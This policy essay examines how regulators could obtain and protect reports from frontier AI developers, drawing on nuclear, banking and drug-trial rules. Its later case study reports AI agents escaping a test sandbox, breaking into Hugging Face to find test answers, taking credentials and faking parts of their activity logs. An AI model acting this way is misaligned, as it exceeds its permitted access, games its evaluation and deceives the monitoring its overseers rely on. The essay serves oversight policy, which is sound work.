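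METR relies on donations, so it avoids the credit-rating agencies' conflict of interest, except that developers let it use their models for free. Its budget is modest. METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) estimated that each of its main areas of work could use about $5 million in 2026, half of what Congress had allowed CAISI's predecessor for a year.

But METR has no legal right to enter a company, so the four developers took part by choice and any of them could refuse next time. METR cannot fine a company that leaves out a document, and it has to negotiate access for each exercise, as it did for its longer study of Anthropic that autumn. Donors could also lose interest. A law could fix the lack of access and penalties by requiring developers to admit an accredited reviewer and making it an offence to give that reviewer false answers. The reviewer would send a full confidential report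 to the regulator, unlike Illinois's auditors, whose reports the developer may redact first.

This would give a small public office access to experts without having to hire them. The office would still need a few specialists of its own to choose good reviewers and understand their findings. The office, not a charity, would also have to decide how to respond to those findings.

### Sharing reports among the states

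If California, New York and Illinois pooled their reports, they might not each need to build a full team. Narayan argues that New York could start without new legislation, using a platform that state financial regulators already share. The three laws are so similar that officials in one state could understand another's filings with little difficulty. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds the same core elements in bills in Michigan and Massachusetts.

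State financial regulators already divide work by letting a group of states carry out one examination of a nationwide payment company on behalf of the rest. New York's office could likewise hire AI specialists with the money it collects from developers and analyse the reports for other states.

Sharing could also make officials less lenient towards a large local employer. By law, federal and state examiners take turns examining many state-chartered banks. Sumit Agarwal and colleagues found in 2014 that federal examiners lowered banks' ratings almost twice as often as state examiners did. California might hesitate to press a developer that pays a lot of tax there, but it would find a warning harder to ignore if New York had read it too.

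The legal obstacles are greater for California and Illinois than for New York. Federal law keeps records confidential when regulators share them through the Nationwide Multistate Licensing System, one of the platforms states use, but only for officials who oversee financial services. New York's AI office will be part of a financial regulator, while California and Illinois send their incident reports to emergency agencies. SB 53 also does not include other states among the bodies that may receive California's incident reports.

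Pooling would not make the reports more informative. If a developer states in its quarterly summary only that its safeguards are adequate, officials in three states will learn no more from it than officials in one. New York is the state best placed to get more detail, because its office can add reporting requirements by rule and share the answers with the other states.

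## What changes when the reports are themselves national-security secrets

If several states shared developers' reports, each would hold a copy that a thief could steal. Bank supervisors face the same problem, but if a leaked bank rating starts a run, the government can stop it by guaranteeing deposits. The danger with a leaked AI report is that it may teach an adversary how to do something dangerous, or how to break into a developer's network and copy a model.

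| Leaked information | Who could suffer | What would end the danger |
|---|---|---|
| A bank's poor rating | The bank, its depositors and perhaps other banks | Government support, a sale or a recovery |
| A gap in a nuclear plant's alarm system | People near that plant | A repair |
| A weak point in the storage of model weights | Anyone a thief could attack with the model | A repair, if nobody has already copied the weights |
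| A method for breaking common encryption | Everyone who still relies on it | Replacing the encryption wherever people use it |

Most of what developers file would be less sensitive than the information in the last two rows. A risk committee's minutes, for example, might interest a competitor but would seldom help anyone carry out an attack. A law could therefore protect the dangerous details without classifying every filing.

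### Nuclear regulators already keep such secrets

According to a Council on Foreign Relations paper, no FINRA examination has produced information that was itself a national-security asset, but an AI evaluator modelled on FINRA soon would. Its access to every developer's unreleased models would also make it one of the world's most valuable targets for spies. The paper warns of two opposite mistakes. The evaluator could turn into an arm of the intelligence agencies without those agencies' protections, or it could avoid sensitive subjects, so that the United States first learned of a dangerous capability from an adversary.

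The claim is not true of regulators in general, though it may well be true of FINRA. Since 1980, US law has let the NRC protect a category called Safeguards Information, which covers how nuclear plants defend themselves against attack and theft. The NRC explained in the Federal Register (2005) that this information is unclassified, but that people who hold it must protect it much like classified material.

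The Code of Federal Regulations' *Protection of Safeguards Information* covers details such as alarm layouts, the number of guards and how fast they arrive, and security weaknesses that a plant has not yet corrected. To see any of this, a person generally needs a specific reason, an FBI criminal-records check and a further background check. Anyone who works on it electronically must use a computer that is not connected to a network unauthorised people can reach.

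According to the Code of Federal Regulations, these duties apply to anyone who produces the information, including a private company, and the NRC can extend them by order. Duties like these would be useful for AI because ordinary classification covers information that the government owns, produces or controls, which would usually exclude a discovery that a developer made on its own.

Courts might resist a rule that stopped researchers from publishing their own mathematics, and the secret might come out anyway. In 1979 a judge temporarily barred the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article about how hydrogen bombs work. The government dropped the case after a newspaper printed similar material.

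Nuclear regulation shows that a civilian agency can inspect private companies and protect what it finds. It is less helpful as a guide to protecting secrets that are not tied to a place. A description of one plant's alarms mainly helps someone attack that plant, whereas a trick that defeats one AI model's safeguards may work on several others.

### The email breach at the Comptroller's office

On 11 February 2025, Microsoft warned the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, about odd activity in its email system. The agency confirmed a breach the next day. The OCC (2025) told bank chief executives in a letter that an intruder had used an account with administrator privileges to get into staff mailboxes containing supervisory information from banks.

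The intruder had been in the Treasury bureau's email system since May 2023, about 21 months, according to S&P Global. The hack exposed more than 150,000 emails from 103 bank regulators, according to a draft letter to Congress cited in CyberScoop's *Treasury bureau notifies Congress that email hack was a major cybersecurity incident*.

Robertson, Bleiberg and colleagues (2025), in *Banks limit information sharing with regulator after major breach*, reported that banks regularly sent the agency assessments of weak points in their computer systems and even the contents of national security letters. These letters are secret government demands for records in terrorism and espionage investigations. In April 2025 it was still unclear who the intruder was or whether they had obtained any of this material. Bank supervisors evidently receive information that a foreign intelligence service would want,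 whether or not FINRA does.

JPMorgan Chase and Bank of New York Mellon stopped sending the OCC information electronically. Citigroup, which was under an OCC enforcement order, kept sending it. A former OCC lawyer told Robertson and colleagues that the banks' refusal signalled a basic breakdown of the agency's authority to examine them. That may be too strong, because examiners stationed at the banks could still read what they needed. An AI regulator that relied entirely on filings would not have had that fallback.

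The OCC's slow communication made the banks' distrust worse. Banks must report such incidents within 36 hours. The OCC published a notice on 26 February but took eight weeks from Microsoft's warning to tell Congress that the breach was a major incident, and some banks learned how bad it was from the press. An AI reporting law could also set a deadline for the regulator to report its own breaches, so that a developer whose secrets had leaked could change its defences before a thief used the information.

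### Government testing moves out of public view

CAISI published evaluations of the Chinese developer DeepSeek's models in September 2025 and May 2026. On 9 June 2026, Amrith Ramkumar reported in *The Wall Street Journal* that Trump administration officials, including the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, had told CAISI to stop publishing its reviews. According to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which summarised his story, the pause would last while agencies carried out the president's June executive order. The story linked the pause to growing concern that models such as Anthropic's Mythos could help people carry out cyberattacks or develop biological weapons. CAISI was expected to keep testing models for other parts of the government.

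The executive order calls for a classified process to measure models' cyber abilities, according to JURIST's *Trump signs executive order calling for government access to frontier AI models*. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides when to share the assessments with developers and researchers, according to a letter from Senator Budd's office (2026).

There are good reasons to keep some of this secret. Secret tests are harder to game, and a detailed result could show an attacker which model to steal. Neither reason fits CAISI's DeepSeek reviews very well, because DeepSeek releases its model weights, so anyone, including the Chinese government, could already run the same tests. In his letter of 26 June, Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, argued that the reviews had helped American businesses avoid insecure products. He asked the White House to let CAISI publish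 as much of its research as possible.

CAISI had still not resumed publication in November, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story. It had a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, and no permanent leader. Two former officials said its staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics worried that officials might alter or mute its findings to suit the technology industry. The story gives no example of such interference, but outsiders would be unlikely to notice it while the reviews stay secret. They also couldn't correct an honest mistake in the way that reviewers of the Reactor Safety Study did in 1978.

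### The cryptographic weaknesses of December 2026

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that they had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. Both companies had told the US government first and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They named no algorithms, restricted access to the findings, and withheld their methods and the exact dates of discovery.

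Telling the government first gave defenders a head start. A company can often repair a software bug within weeks, but a weakness in widely used cryptography may affect millions of products from thousands of suppliers. The remedy is to move to newer standards that were designed to resist quantum computers and do not share the weaknesses. Anthropic and OpenAI now plan to switch their own systems in the first half of 2027, instead of several years from now. If they had published the methods, attackers could have used them long before most organisations were ready.

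The secrecy also caused confusion. On 2 December, the NSA told operators of the government's most sensitive networks to "immediately accelerate" their switch. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reported that the NSA and two other agencies announced the same day that the discoveries posed no "immediate and widespread threat". Two days earlier, Anthropic had published unrelated research on a theoretical attack against the newer standards, which made it harder to tell what the government was warning about. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) found that even cybersecurity experts struggled to judge the danger. Bitcoin fell sharply as investors tried to interpret the warnings.

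Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reduced some of the uncertainty by giving the public a second official opinion without revealing the method. It had learned of the discovery from its American partner through classified channels. On 3 December its chief technology officer confirmed that the discovery was new and valid and concerned algorithms in current use, but would not name the algorithms (Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*).

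Nobody outside the companies and the government can check how quickly they reported. Anthropic and OpenAI describe their reports as prompt, but that claim is hard to test without the dates of discovery. If a law had given the companies 72 hours, only they and government officials would know whether they had met the deadline.

California's SB 53 would probably not have required a report. A model that finds a mathematical weakness during its developer's own tests has not injured anyone or escaped control, so the discovery does not appear to be a "critical safety incident" under the law. If the law had covered it, the developer would have had to send a valuable national-security secret to the state's Office of Emergency Services. Under a better rule, such findings would go to a secure federal office, and the state would learn only that a report exists.

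This is encouraging evidence that developers will volunteer dangerous findings, but it was an easy case because the discovery showed how capable the companies' models were and both companies depend on the cryptography themselves. A developer would have less reason to volunteer that its monitoring had failed for three months.

### When the government is also a customer and an opponent in court

The NSA's warning relied on the companies' disclosures. The agency is part of the Defense Department, which has spent most of 2026 in a legal fight with Anthropic.

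The dispute began over a contract. The department wanted to use Anthropic's Claude models for "all lawful purposes", while Anthropic insisted on its limits on surveillance and weapons, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026). Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then applied the supply-chain-risk label, which lets the government exclude a supplier on security grounds. MeriTalk reported in April that the label kept Anthropic out of defence contracts and stopped other contractors from using Claude in their Pentagon work, though they could use it elsewhere.

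Government lawyers gave a security reason as well as a contractual one. They argued that AI models are so "enormous and opaque" that the department cannot evaluate them as it would hardware, according to NPR's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026). If the department cannot inspect a model for hidden faults, it has to trust the company that trains and updates it. Anthropic replied that the government was punishing it for its views and discouraging debate on an important subject.

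The department had relied on two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts. A federal judge in California temporarily blocked the government's measures in March and ruled for the company again in August, finding that the government had unconstitutionally retaliated against it for its speech. The other case went straight to a federal appeals court in Washington under a 2018 law on the security of government purchasing (Hickey's *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination* (2026)). That court refused in April to suspend the label, although it thought Anthropic would probably suffer some irreparable harm (Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026)). At a hearing in May, two of the three judges questioned whether they could legally second-guess Hegseth.

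The appeals court upheld the label in September. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, the majority accepted the argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. The courts were applying different laws, so one label could fail in court while the other was upheld. Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case.

Suppose a developer in such a dispute told a regulator that it could not rule out hidden misbehaviour in its newest model. An examiner would treat that as a useful warning, but a government lawyer could quote it as proof that the company is an unsafe supplier. A better report would give the lawyer more material to quote. If officials kept the report secret, the public could not tell whether they had quoted it fairly.

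Anthropic shared its cryptographic findings during the litigation, so the conflict has not ended cooperation. The conflict may have more effect on reports about the company's own failures.

One remedy is to limit what the government may do with a report. The Critical Infrastructure Information Act of 2002 lets companies volunteer security information to the Department of Homeland Security. Agencies generally cannot use information submitted in good faith directly against the company in a civil lawsuit without its consent. The Act protects only volunteered information, so a compulsory reporting law would need its own version of this protection. That law could bar purchasing officials and the lawyers who defend their decisions from seeing the reports, while letting the safety regulator use them to enforce safety rules. The Pentagon might then buy a model without knowing about a fault that another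 part of the government had on file. The regulator would need a way to pass on warnings of urgent dangers, with a record of what it sent and why.

### Safeguards and their costs

The simplest way to protect a report is not to copy it. Officials can read the most sensitive records at the developer's premises, as METR did for much of its work at Anthropic and as bank examiners kept doing after the OCC breach. A hacker who got into the regulator's email would then find little about how a developer guards its models. But the developer would keep control of the evidence. It could change a record after the visit, and officials would struggle to compare companies or to show a court what they had read. Examiners could reduce this problem by leaving a sealed, dated copy in a locked container on site. Having examiners in the building would also increase the number of people who might steal something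 from inside it.

Tiered access lets more people see a report's conclusions than its dangerous details. An older version of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's rules gave access to congressional committee members, state governors and international inspectors who had a need to know. An AI regulator could similarly tell state officials that a safeguard had failed, but let only a few cleared specialists read how to defeat it. The security risk is small if few people can see the dangerous details. The harm to accountability can be larger, because officials who each see one part may miss a pattern. Background checks also take time, and a rule that excluded foreign nationals would shut out many of the best AI researchers.

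#### What the public can learn from a summary

Nuclear security offers a good example of a public summary. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Report to Congress on the Security Inspection Program for Commercial Power Reactors* counts 33 mock attacks on nuclear sites in 2025. The defence was effective in 30, marginal in one and ineffective in two. The commission put further details in a nonpublic annex. These totals show the public that some defences failed without revealing much to an attacker.

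The same report shows that totals can be hard to interpret. Security findings fell by 48 per cent in a year, to 64, while inspections fell only from 180 to 162, so findings per inspection fell from about 0.7 in 2024 to 0.4 in 2025. The NRC attributes the fall largely to fewer findings in areas such as cybersecurity and access control, and to a change in its approach to inspection. Readers cannot tell how much of the fall came from better security and how much from the change in approach.

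AI summaries would be even harder to interpret, because AI has no equivalent of the NRC's colour code. The regulator could still publish the number of inspections, the number of serious findings that remained open and how long the oldest had been open. These figures would show if the regulator was failing to act, as Silicon Valley Bank's supervisors did, without describing the weaknesses found. But there are only a handful of developers, so even a total might point to one company, and an adversary could take a rise in open findings as a sign that it was a good time to attack.

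#### Telling legislators in secret

Legislators can read reports that are withheld from the public. US law requires the NRC to send one Senate committee and one House committee an annual report on the results of its mock attacks, in both classified and unclassified form. Congress has had no such routine for CAISI. Senator Budd's letter relied on a newspaper story about the halt to publication, and members were still asking for an explanation in August, according to ABC News.

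A duty to send every unpublished CAISI review to named committees would remedy that and add only a modest security risk, since a few more people could leak the contents. The limits on accountability are more serious. Legislators who read a secret report cannot discuss it with voters or outside scientists, and few have the expertise to challenge it alone, so they would need their own technical staff with security clearances. A committee controlled by the president's party might also be reluctant to embarrass the White House.

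#### Publishing later

Some secrets stop being dangerous to disclose. The Federal Reserve published many of its confidential findings about Silicon Valley Bank within two months of the bank's failure, when disclosure could no longer start a run there. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, the NRC may disclose a security weakness after the plant has corrected it, considering whether other plants have similar systems. Schedules for shipping nuclear material stop being Safeguards Information ten days after the last shipment in a series.

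An AI law could likewise make publication the default once a developer had fixed a fault, and set a date for review. An official who wanted a longer delay would have to give written reasons to the legislators who receive the secret version. That would stop a delay from becoming permanent by neglect. Publication would still be a security risk if another developer had the same fault without knowing it, so the regulator would have to warn other developers first.

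Later publication would work well for a flawed test or a failure to supervise staff, which outsiders could study safely once the company had dealt with it. It would be less suitable for the cryptographic weaknesses, because Britain's timetable gives even the highest-priority systems until the end of 2030 to switch, and some old equipment may never do so. Officials could publish the dates of discovery and of the first report to the government much sooner than the mathematics, and at much less risk. Those dates would let outsiders judge whether the companies had reported promptly.

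## One 2026 incident under banking, nuclear, drug and AI reporting rules

In a serious incident in July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Both companies have published accounts of how it happened, and the important dates are already public.

OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, with their safeguards reduced, in an environment that was supposed to have no direct route to the internet. Agents running on the models got out and broke into Hugging Face to look for answers to the test. According to OpenAI's technical report, a research model that the company never intended to release carried out most of the intrusion. Copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which is on sale, also took part. The agents obtained credentials, private source code and a limited amount of private data. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure*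 (2026) reported no evidence of tampering with its public models and datasets.

### Who knew, and when

| Date (2026) | What happened | Who knew |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May | Agents in training runs get onto the internet without permission | An internal OpenAI team notices at around this time |
| 27 June | A security alert leads to the hacking evaluation | On-call staff, who advise that the evaluation need not stop |
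| 5 July | After an outage, OpenAI finds that agents have taken control of an internal software service | OpenAI's security team and, a day later, the software's maker |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its hacking evaluations | OpenAI |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face | Hugging Face detects the intrusion within days |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the attack without knowing whose model was responsible | Law enforcement and the public |
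| 19 July | A new alert prompts OpenAI to start shutting the evaluation down | OpenAI |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the attack | Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces its role | The public |
| 25 July | OpenAI stops all training and use of the main research model | OpenAI |
| 26 August | OpenAI publishes its technical report | The public |

OpenAI discovered its role almost by accident. The alert on 19 July concerned activity inside its own network. Its investigators then found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and asked Hugging Face to cancel them, but Hugging Face had already cancelled some because of the attack. In *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, Willison (2026) highlights this detail from a talk OpenAI gave in August.

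### What is still unknown

It is unclear when OpenAI first told a government agency about the incident. According to Rozen of Reuters, a White House official said on 23 July that the president's technology adviser, Michael Kratsios, had been briefed. The FBI declined to tell The National (2026) whether OpenAI had reported it. According to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, a company spokesperson said OpenAI had communicated with law enforcement and other authorities, but that account gives no dates.

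No independent investigator has explained why the earlier warnings did not stop the tests. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that the leaders who handled the 5 July incident did not know the significance of what a team had seen in May. The research groups METR and Redwood Research investigated the models' behaviour. But Mission Local reports that OpenAI limited them to the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, and that they agreed not to examine how well the company's safeguards and response had worked.

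### The event under four sets of rules

The nuclear, drug and banking rules do not apply to OpenAI, so the table applies them by analogy. It treats the test environment as a reactor's safety barrier, the research model as an experimental drug, and each company as a bank.

| | Reactor event notice | Drug-trial safety report | Bank incident rule | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Serious damage to a safety barrier | Serious and unexpected harm to a patient, or a laboratory finding of significant risk | Actual or likely serious disruption of the bank's own business | Death, injury, catastrophe, or deception that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk |
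| Does the event qualify? | Yes | Probably, as a laboratory finding | Probably not for OpenAI, arguably for Hugging Face | The state says no, but lawyers could disagree |
| Deadline | 8 hours | 15 days | 36 hours | 15 days |
| Who receives the report | The NRC, which usually publishes it | The FDA and the doctors running trials | The bank's main federal regulator | The Office of Emergency Services |
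| What officials can demand next | A written account, records and access for inspectors | Further data and access for inspectors | Any records, and interviews with staff | Nothing under the reporting rule |
| What they can stop | The reactor | The trial | Practices that endanger the bank | Nothing |

### What counts as an incident

The nuclear rule fits best because it requires operators to report a badly damaged barrier even if no radiation escapes. On that principle, OpenAI would have had something to report in late May, when agents first got onto the internet, and again on 5 July, without waiting for the agents to harm another company.

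Drug sponsors mostly report harm to patients, but they must also report laboratory or animal results that suggest a significant risk to people. Although nobody was physically hurt at Hugging Face, a model that repeatedly escapes its test environment is a similar kind of finding. A sponsor would have to report it only after judging the risk significant, and OpenAI's staff did not initially see their findings as a significant risk.

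The banking rule fits worst, despite being the only one of the three written for computer incidents. It covers incidents that disrupt a bank's operations, or are reasonably likely to, in a way that seriously affects its customers, its revenue or the financial system. OpenAI said the incident had no effect on its customers' data or its products. A bank in OpenAI's position could argue that it had nothing to report, even though its software had attacked another company. Hugging Face, as the victim, would have had more reason to report. An AI law that copied the 36-hour banking rule word for word would miss many cases in which a developer's model harms others.

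#### Whether SB 53 applied

Jonathan Snow of California's Office of Emergency Services told legislators on 10 August that the incident fell below SB 53's threshold and that the companies' disclosures had been voluntary, according to CalMatters' transcript, *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2026). When a legislator asked whether his office had received any reports through its SB 53 portal, Snow said it was working with OpenAI and Anthropic but did not give a number.

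Three of the law's four definitions are easy to rule out, because nobody was hurt and the damage fell short of a catastrophe as the law defines it. The remaining one covers a model that deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring. The Institute for Law & AI thinks the incident may have met one or more parts of this definition, but finds it far less clear that it met all of them.

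A lawyer arguing that OpenAI had to report the incident could cite METR's finding, described by Mission Local, that agents had faked parts of their own activity logs, which looks like deception aimed at the company's monitoring. OpenAI's lawyer could reply that the agents were mainly trying to pass a test, and that breaking through a technical barrier is different from deceiving anyone.

The two might also disagree about the law's exception for deception during "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior". KQED reads the exception as covering the kind of test OpenAI was running. But OpenAI designed the test to measure hacking of assigned targets, not deception of OpenAI, so the exception arguably doesn't apply. Some of the earlier escapes also happened during training rather than an evaluation.

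The state would find it hardest to prove that the deception demonstrated a materially higher catastrophic risk. It could argue that the agents had shown they could carry out a complex attack on a real company without human direction, and that OpenAI itself called the incident a "warning shot". OpenAI could answer that its normal safeguards were off, the main model was not for release, and the damage was limited. SB 53 does not say how to measure an increase in risk, so a court would have little guidance.

 

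The state's view does not settle the question, because the Attorney General enforces the law and has opened an investigation into the hack. A broader definition would still leave some disputes. The EU's rules cover more kinds of incident, but the Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* found that OpenAI had not reported a separate May 2026 incident, and suggested legal uncertainty might be part of the reason. OpenAI now wants California to strengthen SB 53, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

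### When the deadline starts

If SB 53 had applied and OpenAI had discovered the incident on 20 July, its report would have been due by 4 August. The company told the public on 21 July, so the deadline would have made no difference. An earlier starting point would have mattered much more, because OpenAI opened a security incident at 19:50 UTC on 5 July, before the agents first extracted information from Hugging Face's systems at 04:38 UTC on 11 July. The table shows when a report would have been due if each deadline had started on 5 July.

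| Deadline | Report due (UTC) | Compared with the intrusion |
|---|---|---|
| 8 hours, for a damaged reactor barrier | 6 July, 03:50 | Five days before |
| 36 hours, for banks | 7 July, 07:50 | Nearly four days before |
| 72 hours, for AI developers in New York and Illinois from 2027 | 8 July, 19:50 | More than two days before |
| 15 days, for drug trials and SB 53 | 20 July, 19:50 | Nine days after it began |

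Any of the three shorter deadlines would have given officials a chance to act before the attack, provided OpenAI recognised on 5 July that it had a reportable incident. The bank deadline starts only when the bank determines that an incident qualifies, and SB 53's starts on discovery. A company that misunderstands a warning can therefore meet its deadline and still report too late. A trigger such as "an agent reached the internet without permission" would leave less to judgement than one based on catastrophic risk.

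### What officials could have asked for or stopped

A report sent on 6 July might have described little more than an outage and a compromised internal service, so its value would have depended on what officials asked next. If an official had asked whether anything similar had happened before, OpenAI would have had to search its records and might have connected the new incident with the May observation and the June alert. A bank examiner or nuclear inspector can insist on an answer to that question, but California's Office of Emergency Services cannot. The state's Attorney General can, however, demand documents in an investigation, as the FTC has done federally.

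The FDA has the most relevant power to stop an experiment. It can suspend a drug trial through an order called a clinical hold, by telephone if necessary, and the sponsor cannot resume until the agency agrees. The order applies to products not yet on sale, so a similar power would cover a research model that a developer never planned to release. A regulator with that power could have used it on 6 July to keep OpenAI from restarting its evaluations the next day. But the regulator would have needed to understand the danger better than the company's own security leaders did.

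### What developers did without an order

After OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic searched its own test records and found the intrusions into real companies that it disclosed between July and September. Its representative, Kyla Guru, said at the California hearing that an outside evaluator had left internet access on because of a miscommunication. Anthropic stopped the tests and told the affected organisations. Its disclosures are good evidence that one company's openness can prompt another to look for similar problems. They also show a gap in SB 53. Guru said one of the models involved was not a frontier model, so the law's incident definitions would exclude it however much harm it did.

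OpenAI also stopped work without an order, though not all at once. On 19 July it began shutting down the evaluation about five and a half hours after the alert. It took until 25 July to stop all training and use of the main research model, and on 29 July it found and shut down another version from the same family. According to reporting quoted by thezvi, in August it paused training of its upcoming Astra model for two weeks and kept a larger training run on hold.

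In its technical report, OpenAI also promises new halt procedures. These will specify the severity levels at which staff must contain a misbehaving model and who can order work paused or ended.

The pauses required sacrifice, so they are stronger evidence of restraint than a promise would be. But they came after a public embarrassment, while legislators and investigators were watching, so they are weaker evidence of what a developer would do if nobody outside knew of a problem. Clearer procedures help only if staff recognise the danger. On 27 June, OpenAI's staff could have stopped the evaluation but advised that this was unnecessary.
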